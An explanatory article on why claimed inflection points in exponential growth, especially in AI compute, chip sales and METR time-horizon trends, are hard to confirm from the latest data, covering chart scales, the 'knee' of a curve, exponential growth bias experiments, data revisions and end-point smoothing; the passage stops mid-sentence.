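# Inflection points in exponential growth and why they are hard to identify in real time

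## Exponential growth and the different changes called inflection points

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, as a population does if it doubles each year or a debt does if it compounds at a fixed interest rate. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. People often say that a fast-growing quantity has "reached an inflection point", usually meaning that it has begun to grow much faster than before. It is hard to tell from the data whether this has happened while the newest figures are still coming in.

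The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which Emberson wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles statistics on the AI industry. On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, four years of growth at that rate appears as a line that stays near the bottom for most of its width and then climbs almost straight up at the right-hand edge. This idealised curve rises by the same factor every year, even though it looks as if something changed in the last one. Growth in the real stock of chips may also have sped up or slowed down along the way, but the steep part of the curve is not evidence of that.

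### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Growth is exponential if a quantity grows by a constant factor at each step, however slowly. The Laboratorium's *Today's Usage Gripe*, a blog post about careless uses of "exponentially", gives the example of a quantity that grows by a factor of 1.0000001 at each step, which is exponential growth but will look flat for a very long time. The post also points out that two data points, a small one followed by a large one, fit almost any kind of curve.

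A curve can also get steeper without growing exponentially. HubSpot, a software company, gave its revenue growth as 41 per cent a year, which implies a constant rate. Smart Bear's *The Elephant in the room* (2022) found that the yearly rate had fallen from 60 per cent to around 30. The chart still got steeper every year because the revenue added each year rose from $17 million to $23 million, $28 million and $34 million.

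"Growth rate" here always has this proportional sense. It can be expressed as the number of times a quantity doubles in a year or as the factor by which it grows in a year. The base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is how long one doubling takes at the current rate. Emberson's yearly factor of 3.3 equals 1.72 doublings a year, and twelve months divided by 1.72 gives the seven months in the title.

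A series that doubles every six months, so twice a year, makes a convenient example:

| Months since the start | Value | Added in the last six months | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The amounts added keep doubling, while the logarithm goes up by one each time. A logarithmic scale spaces values by their logarithms, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the five values lie on a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Steady exponential growth at any rate is a straight line on this scale, and a change in the growth rate shows as a bend.

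### Why an exponential has no inflection point

The first derivative of a curve, y′, is its steepness, and the second derivative, y″, is the rate at which the steepness changes. The curve bends upward where y″ is positive and downward where it is negative. At an inflection point, y″ changes sign. It can also reach zero without changing sign. For example, y = x⁴ has a second derivative of zero at x = 0 but bends upward on both sides, so x = 0 is not an inflection point.

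Now write exponential growth as y = A·exp(kt), where A is the starting value, t is time and k is a positive constant (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the doubling time). Differentiating twice takes two lines:

y′ = k·A·exp(kt)

y″ = k²·A·exp(kt)

All three factors in the second line are positive at every date, so y″ never changes sign. The curve therefore bends upward everywhere and has no inflection point, so any point marked as one is arbitrary.

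Business people use the phrase more loosely. Intel's chairman, Grove (1998), in *Keynote Transcript*, applied "strategic inflection point" to any change in a company's surroundings that forces it to change its basic strategy, and warned that "you will never find it in data". Dictionary.com's entry for *inflection point* now lists a decisive change as a second meaning, alongside the mathematical one. The two meanings can conflict. Phillips, Hwang and Limprayoon (2016), in *Inflection points and industry change*, note that calculus students know the inflection point of an S-shaped growth curve as the place where growth starts to slow. The marketing manager in Status-Q's *Reflections on Inflections* (2019), who expects sales to "have an inflection point in Q1 next year", may literally be forecasting slower sales growth.

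### Five different claims

Someone who says that a growing quantity has hit an inflection point may mean any of five things, which lead to very different forecasts. To compare them, suppose the last value in the table, 16, is today's. If the quantity keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 256 in two years.

Sometimes the claim is only that the series has reached its knee, the place where a curve seems to turn steeply upward on an ordinary chart. The knee's position depends on the chart's scale and the period it covers, and on a logarithmic chart the same growth is a straight line with no knee. Reaching the knee is therefore no reason to change the forecast of 256. The forecast may still be a shock, because sixteenfold growth in two years is a lot. Someone who takes it in for the first time may well mistake a change in their own expectations for a change in the world.

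A level jump is a one-off rise after which growth continues at its old rate. Suppose the series doubles overnight from 16 to 32 because a large producer has started up, or because statisticians have begun to count one they used to leave out. On an ordinary chart, this appears as a vertical step, after which the curve is twice as steep at each date as it would have been without the jump. This is easy to mistake for faster growth. On a logarithmic chart, the periods before and after the jump appear as parallel lines, one doubling apart. After two years the value is 512, twice what it would have been, and the ratio is the same after ten years, so the series always reaches each value six months early.

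The lead does grow after a break, which is a lasting change in the growth rate. If the doubling time drops from six months to four, for example, the series doubles three times a year instead of twice. On a logarithmic chart, this appears as two straight lines meeting at an angle. On an ordinary chart, the curve becomes half again as steep on the day of the break, but the kink is easy to miss because the curve was already getting steeper. After two years at the new rate, the series has doubled six times and reached 1,024, which is four times the old forecast. That ratio doubles with every further year.

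A break can also be a slowdown, and real data are not always enough to show which kind of change took place. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That could be a break, from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. It could also be a level jump spread over a year, if sales were already growing at about the present rate before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. The records are too short to tell which, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has figures only from 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers.

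In superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so doubling times shorten. In a real series, no date divides an old pace from a new one, but to simplify the comparison, this example starts the rise today. If the rate starts at two doublings a year and climbs steadily to three after one year and four after two, it averages three over the two years, which again makes six doublings and a value of 1,024. On an ordinary chart, nobody could tell this curve by eye from any other steep one, but on a logarithmic chart it bends upward smoothly, with no corner. If instead each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from six months, infinitely many doublings fit into five years, so the formula has to fail before then, however well it fits at first. Whether growth accelerates abruptly or smoothly also affects the choice of method. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI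 Benchmarks* models an acceleration with a single breakpoint, but acknowledges that real ones might be more continuous and need their own methods.

The midpoint of an S-curve is the one case in which the mathematical term fits. (A level jump spread over a few weeks also produces two small inflection points, but they aren't what people mean by the term.) A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and has its inflection point at half the ceiling. If today's 16 is the midpoint, the ceiling is 32. If the early doublings took six months, the curve will reach about 30 in two years, less than an eighth of the steady forecast.

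On an ordinary chart the midpoint is the steepest part of the curve, and the months around it bring the largest additions so far, so an observer can easily mistake it for a takeoff. Nothing marks the midpoint on the logarithmic chart, because the line has been bending downward from the start. By then the growth rate has fallen to half its early value, and in the last six months this series would have grown by half instead of doubling. A Smart Bear found a similar slowdown at Facebook, whose user numbers grew exponentially for only about four years and then in nearly a straight line for most of two decades. Growth can also pick up again after it levels off. Phillips and colleagues cite work by Sood and Tellis on 23 technologies in six markets, where plateaus followed by fresh sharp rises were the norm and a single clean S-curve was rare.

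Extending each version of the series to a third year brings out how easily they pass for one another:

| What happens from today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a knee: growth goes on as before | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Level jump from 16 to 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Break to three doublings a year | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Superexponential growth | 91 | 1,024 | about 23,000 |
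| Midpoint of an S-curve | 26 | 30 | 31.5 |

The level jump and the break give the same value after one year, and the break and the superexponential curve give the same value after two, so a single later reading cannot tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires the path between readings, and the data are often not clean enough to show it. Noise, the scatter of data points around the underlying trend, is easiest to compare with these changes when it is also measured in doublings. Epoch AI gives most of its chip estimates a 90 per cent interval of about a factor of 1.5 either way, which is nearly 0.6 of a doubling and more than half the size of the level jump in the example.

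### The AI measures in dispute

Claims of a turn in AI usually rest on one of four measures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. H100-equivalents express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, count as 2.3 million. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased.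 According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, giving more credit for success on harder benchmarks.

The ECI needs separate handling because its best score to date has risen by a steady 14 or so points a year since September 2024. Steady growth in points is already a straight line on an ordinary chart, and taking logarithms would make it curve.

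### Which questions to ask, and in what order

The easiest checks on a claimed inflection point should come first. The first is to identify which of the five changes the claim describes, because a knee needs no explanation and the midpoint of an S-curve is the opposite of a takeoff. The next is to redraw the series on a logarithmic scale, unless it is an index like the ECI. Many claims fail at this step because the line is straight. If the line does bend near its end, the last few points need checking, since they may be provisional estimates or may count something that the earlier points left out. If they hold up, the next step is to work out how long a change of the claimed size would take to stand out from the noise. Until that much time has passed, the only option is to wait. After that, an analyst can test for a break without assuming that its date was known beforehand, then compare the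 rival curves (steady, broken, accelerating, levelling off) by how well each one predicts figures that came in after the fit.

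## Why steady exponential growth looks vertical at its latest point

The vertical axis on a chart of a growing quantity usually runs from zero to the latest value. When new figures arrive, the axis has to extend to fit them, and the older figures shrink towards the bottom. With exponential growth, the shrinking exactly cancels the growth, so a chart of the latest five years has the same shape whichever year it ends in, with a long flat stretch and a steep finish.

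### The same curve from every date

Take a series that starts at 1 and doubles every T months. After t months its value is 2^(t/T), and s months after that it is

2^((t + s)/T) = 2^(s/T) × 2^(t/T)

The factor 2^(s/T) does not depend on t, so moving the chart s months later multiplies every value by the same number. If the doubling time is six months, moving the chart five years later multiplies every value by 2^10, or 1,024. A chart of the five years to 2031 therefore looks the same as a chart of the five years to 2026, except that the numbers on its vertical axis are 1,024 times larger.

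Mathematicians call this property self-similarity. Among continuous curves, only exponentials have it in this form. A parabola, for example, has a lowest point, and relabeling the axis does not change its date. No date on an exponential stands out like that, so a reader who sees only the curve's shape cannot tell how far along it the present is.

The last few doublings take up most of the chart's height. The last one covers the top half, the last two cover the top three quarters, and the last 3.3 cover the top 90 per cent, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If the quantity doubles every six months, 3.3 doublings take about 20 months. All earlier growth is in the bottom tenth of the chart, which covers the first 40 months of a five-year chart or the first 100 months of a ten-year chart.

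### Where the knee falls

The knee is roughly where the drawn line bends most sharply, and geometry has a measure for that. Curvature is the rate at which a line changes direction along its length. Suppose the chart is a square with sides of length 1, spans N doublings and has the latest value in its top right corner. If u is the distance from the left edge and v is the height, the curve is

v = 2^(N(u − 1)) = exp(a(u − 1)), with a = N·ln 2

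The slope of the drawn line is v′ = a·v, and its second derivative is v″ = a²·v, which is the same as a·v′. The general formula for curvature is v″/(1 + v′²)^(3/2). With m standing for the slope v′, this becomes

curvature = a·m/(1 + m²)^(3/2)

Curvature is small where the line is nearly flat or nearly vertical, and it peaks in between. Setting the derivative of curvature with respect to the slope m to zero leaves 1 + m² − 3m² = 0, so m = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The knee is where the drawn line climbs at about 35 degrees.

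That slope is in centimetres up per centimetre across, so it depends on the drawing. To find the date, divide the slope by a, which gives the knee's height, v = 1/(√2·a). The number of doublings from there to the top of the chart is the base-2 logarithm of 1/v:

doublings from the knee to the present = log₂(√2·ln 2·N) ≈ log₂ N − 0.03

The knee appears 3.3 doublings before the present on a chart that spans 10 doublings, and 4.3 doublings before the present on one that spans 20. If the chart is twice as wide as it is tall, the knee appears one doubling closer to the present.

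For the series that doubles every six months, square charts give these dates:

| Chart drawn in | Period shown | Doublings shown | Knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | five years | 10 | February 2025 |
| October 2026 | ten years | 20 | August 2024 |
| October 2031 | five years | 10 | February 2030 |
| October 2031 | ten years | 20 | August 2029 |

Two people who look at the same series on the same day can therefore disagree by six months about when it "took off" because one of them plotted more history. Five years later, both knees will have moved forward five years. Anyone who had named February 2025 as the turning point would find that date in the flat part of the new ten-year chart, at about a ten-thousandth of its height, which is a hundredth of a millimetre above the axis on a chart 10 centimetres tall.

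Rueter (2017) shows the same effect with human population, which textbooks often draw as a "J" or a hockey stick. He calculates an imaginary population that grows by 0.22 per cent a year for 7,000 years. On an ordinary chart it makes the familiar J, although its growth rate never changes. By the formula above, the knee on a square chart would lie about 1,400 years before the end. The real population's growth rate did rise, to about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, but the J is not evidence of that rise because it would have appeared anyway.

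### Kurzweil's knee and Altman's smooth curve

The futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to spread the idea that exponential growth has a knee. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes such growth as almost unnoticeable at first and explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". The physicist Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that a pure exponential has no such transition. The derivation above supports his objection, because where the curve appears to bend depends on how the graph is scaled.

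Kurzweil has a partial defence. Growth becomes noticeable when the quantity reaches a size that people care about, and if that size is fixed in advance, the date of reaching it does not depend on how the growth is charted. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted human-level AI for around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers for around 2045, both thresholds of this kind. But a series can cross a threshold without any change in its growth rate, and the bend in the chart does not help predict when it will. Kurzweil also argued that the growth rate itself rises in some technologies, but this is a claim of superexponential growth and needs separate evidence.

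Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the exponential of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. The six-month doubling example fits this description, because from any date the value five years ahead is 1,024 times the current value and the value five years back is 1/1,024 of it.

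Yet the essay's opening lines declare that "the takeoff has started". On a smooth exponential, no date fits that description better than any other. Altman does have a separate argument for faster growth: AI tools speed up AI research, and the money AI earns pays for more data centres. If that is right, the growth rate should rise. Checking this requires measuring the growth rate, because the curve ahead would look vertical even if the rate stayed constant. A year later Altman went further, saying on a July 2026 podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*).

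### How people misjudge exponential growth

People also underestimate exponential growth, which adds to the effect of the chart. Suppose a quantity doubles each period, and someone forecasts each new value by adding the latest increase again. After seeing 4 and 8, they expect 12 but get 16. After 8 and 16, they expect 24 but get 32. Each result is a third higher than the forecast for as long as the doubling continues, so each time they could naturally conclude that growth has just sped up.

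People tend to underestimate such growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people an index over five successive years and asked for its value five years later. One of their series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the answer is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants estimated less than half the correct figure, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth.

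Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the model that fitted those answers. If the true yearly factor is e^b, people extrapolate as if it were α·e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they take into account and α is a general readiness to name large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, someone who sees the series above as numbers would predict about 400 instead of 22,026, and someone who sees it as a graph would predict about 180. α varied a good deal between people, so some guessed much higher without being more sensitive to the growth itself.

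One could object that five numbers do not determine a rule, and that people may simply be fitting some other curve. The psychologist Gregory Jones proposed in 1977 that they fit the simplest polynomial that passes through the points. This can be tested, because the more points people see, the higher the polynomial's forecast. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of exponential growth. For the series from 3 to 148, the equations they fitted to the answers imply these typical responses:

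| Points shown | Forecast from the simplest polynomial | Typical answer | Forecast from the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

The answers fell as the number of points rose, which is the opposite of what Jones's idea predicts. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, and those differences are smaller when the points are closer together. If the result holds for published statistics as well as classroom puzzles, switching from yearly to monthly figures would make intuitive forecasts worse.

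The bias also affects how people see the recent past. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. People who remember steady exponential growth as a straight line will think that the latest figures have broken away from it.

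Knowing about the bias gives little protection against it. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83 and 91 per cent of the people asked to predict case numbers thought that others would guess too low, but most then guessed too low themselves. Giving them the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate helped. Timmers and Wagenaar got better answers by inverting the series, so that it fell from 22,026 towards 3. About a quarter of their students then extrapolated correctly. A price index could be inverted in the same way, by asking how much petrol a dollar buys.

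### Linear and logarithmic charts

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extrapolate trends from scatterplots. Participants' extrapolations of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased, but they underestimated noisy exponential trends. They did so less on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

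Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic appeared in four versions, on a linear or logarithmic scale with a vertical axis ending at 1,000 or 10,000. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31 per cent a day, estimates from the logarithmic charts were nearly correct, and for the two slowest they were more accurate than those from the linear charts. For faster epidemics, estimates were least accurate with the linear chart ending at 10,000, and accuracy hardly differed among the other three versions. Growth slowed from day to day, to imitate a real epidemic, so the correct continuation on the logarithmic scale was not quite a straight line.

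The best-known evidence against logarithmic charts comes from an April 2020 experiment, reported in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April. Half of them saw it on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. They were asked whether deaths had risen more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. According to the researchers' blog post, *The public doesn’t understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, but only 41 per cent of the logarithmic group did. On a similar question about an invented infection, the paper's regression results imply scores of 92 and 10 per cent. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so 10 per cent suggests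 a systematic mistake. Most readers who got the logarithmic chart wrong probably took the steeper part of the line for the larger increase in deaths, when it showed the faster growth rate.

The logarithmic group also forecast worse. On average, it predicted 71,250 deaths by 25 April and the linear group predicted 63,429, while the actual number was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high because growth was already slowing, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle steady exponential growth.

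A commenter on the blog post raised the more important objection that all the questions concerned amounts of change over a week, which a linear chart shows directly. The logarithmic group might have done better if the researchers had asked whether the spread of the virus had slowed after a certain date. Romano and colleagues replied that they could not rule this out. That untested question matters most to anyone who wants to know whether growth has changed pace. The right scale does seem to depend on the task. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment with Lithuanian participants, found that linear charts were easier for reading off values and logarithmic charts were better for predicting.

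It is less clear whether the scale changes what people want done. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups supported confinement equally and expected it to last equally long. The researchers suggest that people had already made up their minds or had seen plenty of both kinds of chart. In the American experiment, the logarithmic group was less worried about the health crisis, but the difference was small and was significant at the 5 per cent level only with a full set of controls.

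### What a logarithmic chart hides

A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, which makes absolute size hard to see. On a chart that spans ten doublings, the last one takes up a tenth of the height, yet it adds as much as the previous total. Emberson found that the stock of AI chips was growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 70 per cent of the capacity in place at any time is less than a year old. Someone who has to find electricity for those chips needs to know the amounts, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart shouldn't reassure them. Romano and colleagues suspect that a flattening logarithmic curve made some of their participants think the epidemic was nearly over, when thousands of people were still dying every week.

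A logarithmic scale can also make a real break look slight. Suppose a series doubles every six months for four years and then every four months for one year. On a square logarithmic chart running from the first value to the last, the line climbs at 42 degrees and then at 54. The final value is twice what the old trend would have given, but the point is only 9 per cent of the chart's height above that trend. With a longer history, the gap looks even smaller, because the extra doubling takes up less of the chart's height. A reader can easily miss such a slight bend, and measurement error can hide it or produce a similar one.

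### Redrawing a chart that seems to take off

No single chart answers every question, so it is worth drawing the same data in three ways.

1. Plot the series on a logarithmic scale and lay a straight line through the part before the supposed turn. If the later points follow that line, the turn came from the ordinary scale. Only departures from the line matter here, since its steepness still depends on the shape of the chart.

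2. Plot the growth rate itself, period by period. For each period, take the base-2 logarithm of the last value divided by the first, then divide by the length of the period in years. The slight bend in the example above becomes a step from two doublings a year to three, which is much harder to overlook. The periods must be of equal length and not too short, because small errors in the values cause large swings in short-term growth rates.

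3. Go back to the ordinary scale and cut the chart off one year earlier, then two, then three. Each version should cover the same number of years and end at its own highest value. If growth has been steady, every version has the same steep finish, and with a six-month doubling time its last year always fills 75 per cent of the height. In the example with a break, the last year fills 87.5 per cent of the newest chart and 75 per cent of the older ones. Where past editions of the data survive, the older charts should use the figures that people had at the time.

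## Checking whether the newest data points can be trusted

A bend that still appears on a logarithmic chart often depends on the last two or three points. These deserve more suspicion than the rest, because people have had little time to correct them and there are no later points to show whether they were flukes. An error at the end of a series looks like a change in the growth rate instead of standing out from its neighbours as it would in the middle.

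### Late reports and revised figures

Some of the newest figures are too low because reports are still coming in. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months and a statistical office publishes its total each quarter. The first count of any quarter includes 80 per cent of the true total, the second, three months later, includes 95 per cent, and the third is complete. True growth is half a doubling a quarter. But the newest chart shows the last quarter at 80 per cent of its true height and the one before at 95 per cent, which reduces the apparent growth between them by a quarter of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 80/95 is −0.25). Growth therefore appears to have just halved, and every later edition of the chart will show the same false slowdown in its own latest quarter.

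Incomplete recent counts can make growth appear to slow. Anyone who has kept earlier versions of the data can check for this by comparing the first published count for each period with the first published count for the period before. If both include 80 per cent of the true total, the shortfall cancels out of the growth rate. Without earlier versions, the number of reports behind each data point can help. If it drops towards the end, the latest periods may be incomplete, and the analysis should stop before them.

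Missing points can also hide a speed-up. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated from Anthropic's benchmark index that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out, which would mean that the growth rate itself had changed.

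The estimated speed-up depends on only a few data points. METR's 95 per cent interval for it runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which easily includes the older figure. The comparison also needs the same kind of date for every model. Dating old models by public release and new ones by first use inside the company would shift the end of the curve to the left and make it look steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't rerun the estimate.

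Statisticians revise even complete reports, such as chip-sales estimates, as they correct errors and replace guesses with measurements. When this happens, different editions give different values for the same date. The analyst can measure, in doublings, how far earlier points moved between their first published values and the values they settled at. If first estimates usually move by a third of a doubling, an apparent turn of a quarter of a doubling is not evidence of a real one. If they usually move in the same direction, the analyst can correct the newest points in advance.

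### Changed definitions and a full scale

A new definition that applies only from a certain date usually makes the series jump on that date, so a jump there is suspect. Applying the new definition to the whole series removes the jump but can change the slope, because it may raise recent values and lower old ones. Finding out how much of a change comes from the definition requires measuring the same items under both definitions.

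The newest data points are also less reliable when a test nears its ceiling. Once AI systems solve nearly all the questions, their scores bunch up below 100 per cent and progress appears to slow. If the scores are converted to a measure with no upper limit, progress can instead appear to speed up, because a few more correct answers near the ceiling produce a very large gain. In both cases, few hard questions remain unsolved, and the error interval extends much further up than down. Recalculating without a few of the hardest questions shows how much the result depends on them.

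### Record-setters and bunched releases

Many charts of AI progress show only models that beat every earlier one. Such a chart can never fall, and its points tend to be too high, because a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error favours it. Suppose several models have the same true ability and the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The top score will be above the true level by an average of 0.28 of a doubling with two models and 0.77 with ten. If the number of models released each quarter rises from two to ten, the records rise by about half a doubling without any real progress.

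A chart that plots only records also hides a stall. If a year passes without a new record, the chart's last point is a year old. One remedy is to extend the last record as a flat line to the present, and another is to plot every model in a class chosen in advance, whether or not it set a record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses both. Besides the usual record-setters, it analyses a daily series that carries the best value forward and a set of all main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held for each choice of data.

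Release dates can also distort the apparent growth rate. Suppose a laboratory finishes two models six months apart, the second twice as capable as the first. It holds the first back for three months and releases the second immediately. A chart by release date shows capability doubling in three months, although the laboratory worked at its usual pace. An analyst can detect this by measuring growth over a longer span, where the same delay has less effect on the measured rate.

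*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a real example of two data points close together in time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Those two points alone give a doubling time of about two months. OpenAI had released GPT-5 six months before Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at 3.6 hours. Measured from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about three and a half months.

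A burst of releases also distorts a fitted line, because each model counts as one point, so quarters with many releases get more weight. In the fourth version of its data, Epoch AI draws a straight line between successive records and reads off a value for every day, which gives each month the same weight.

### Why smoothing fails at the last point

Analysts often smooth a noisy series before they judge its growth. In the middle of the series, the smoothed value uses points from both sides. At the end there are no later points, so the method gives more weight to the points that are available.

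A common way to smooth a growth rate is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of five successive quarterly values, y₁ to y₅. By least squares, the slope of that line is

(−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅)/10 doublings per quarter

The middle value does not appear, so an error there leaves the slope alone. The first and last values count most. Suppose true growth is a steady two doublings a year and a single value comes out half a doubling too high. When it is the newest of the five, it adds 0.1 of a doubling per quarter, or 0.4 a year. As new quarters arrive, the faulty value moves back through the window:

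| Quarters since the faulty value arrived | Apparent doublings per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |

One bad number has made growth appear to accelerate and then slow. It also shifts the height of the fitted line. At the newest point, the line moves by 60 per cent of that point's error, compared with 20 per cent for a point in the middle of the window.

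One way to test a smoothing method is to cut the series off at earlier dates, run the method each time, and compare its last value with the value it gives for that date using all the data now available. The economists Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden did this for the American economy in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002). The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain, and central banks use it when they set interest rates. Nobody can observe sustainable output, so economists estimate it by drawing a smooth trend through past output. The current gap, which central banks need for today's decision, therefore depends on the last point of that trend.

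Orphanides and van Norden took the output figures available at each past date, applied several standard methods of estimating the trend, and recorded the gap between output and trend for the latest quarter. They then recalculated the gaps for the same quarters using data available years later. The revisions were of the same order of magnitude as the gaps themselves, so an economy that seemed to be running 2 per cent below its trend could turn out to have been on it, or 4 per cent below. The errors lasted a long time, and the real-time estimates were badly biased around the turning points of the business cycle, when policymakers most needed them.

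To separate the effect of data revisions from that of missing later quarters, Orphanides and van Norden calculated output gaps from the revised figures but cut the data off at each past quarter. Revisions mattered, but most of the error in the real-time estimates came from the missing later quarters, so better first figures would not have eliminated it. Methods that also used inflation data were no more reliable.

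Economists usually work with the logarithm of output, so their trend is the same straight or gently bending line that a reader looks for on a logarithmic chart of computing power. A smoothed curve that turns up at the right-hand end of such a chart may therefore also straighten out when the next few points arrive, even if nobody revises the earlier figures.

### METR's chart and its changing ruler

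METR's time horizons show several of these faults at work on one series, and METR has published enough detail to measure them. METR runs each AI system on the tasks in its suite several times and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a skilled person time t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log h − log t)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

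In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others. It also re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, which makes the effect of the new ruler visible:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
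| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones, so the trend line became steeper. From that version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, a span of 21 months, the old suite gives 4.0 doublings and the new one 5.9, which cuts the doubling time from 5.2 months to 3.6 for the same two models. Comparing two hand-picked models exaggerates the effect, but when METR fits a trend to all its models since 2023, the doubling time still falls from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall and may well be right, but the faster pace still came partly from the choice of tasks.

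METR had also moved to new software for running the tests. To measure the effect of that change, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the revisions.

The next revision came in March. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, which made the trend steeper. Removing the penalty cut the recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is 0.32 of a doubling, or less than six weeks of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. The change is hardly noticeable on the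 whole chart, but someone comparing the last two points to see whether progress had sped up might notice it.

### Too few long tasks

The bigger problem is a shortage of tasks that the best models still fail. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

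The formula shows what this does to the estimates. Solving it for the horizon gives

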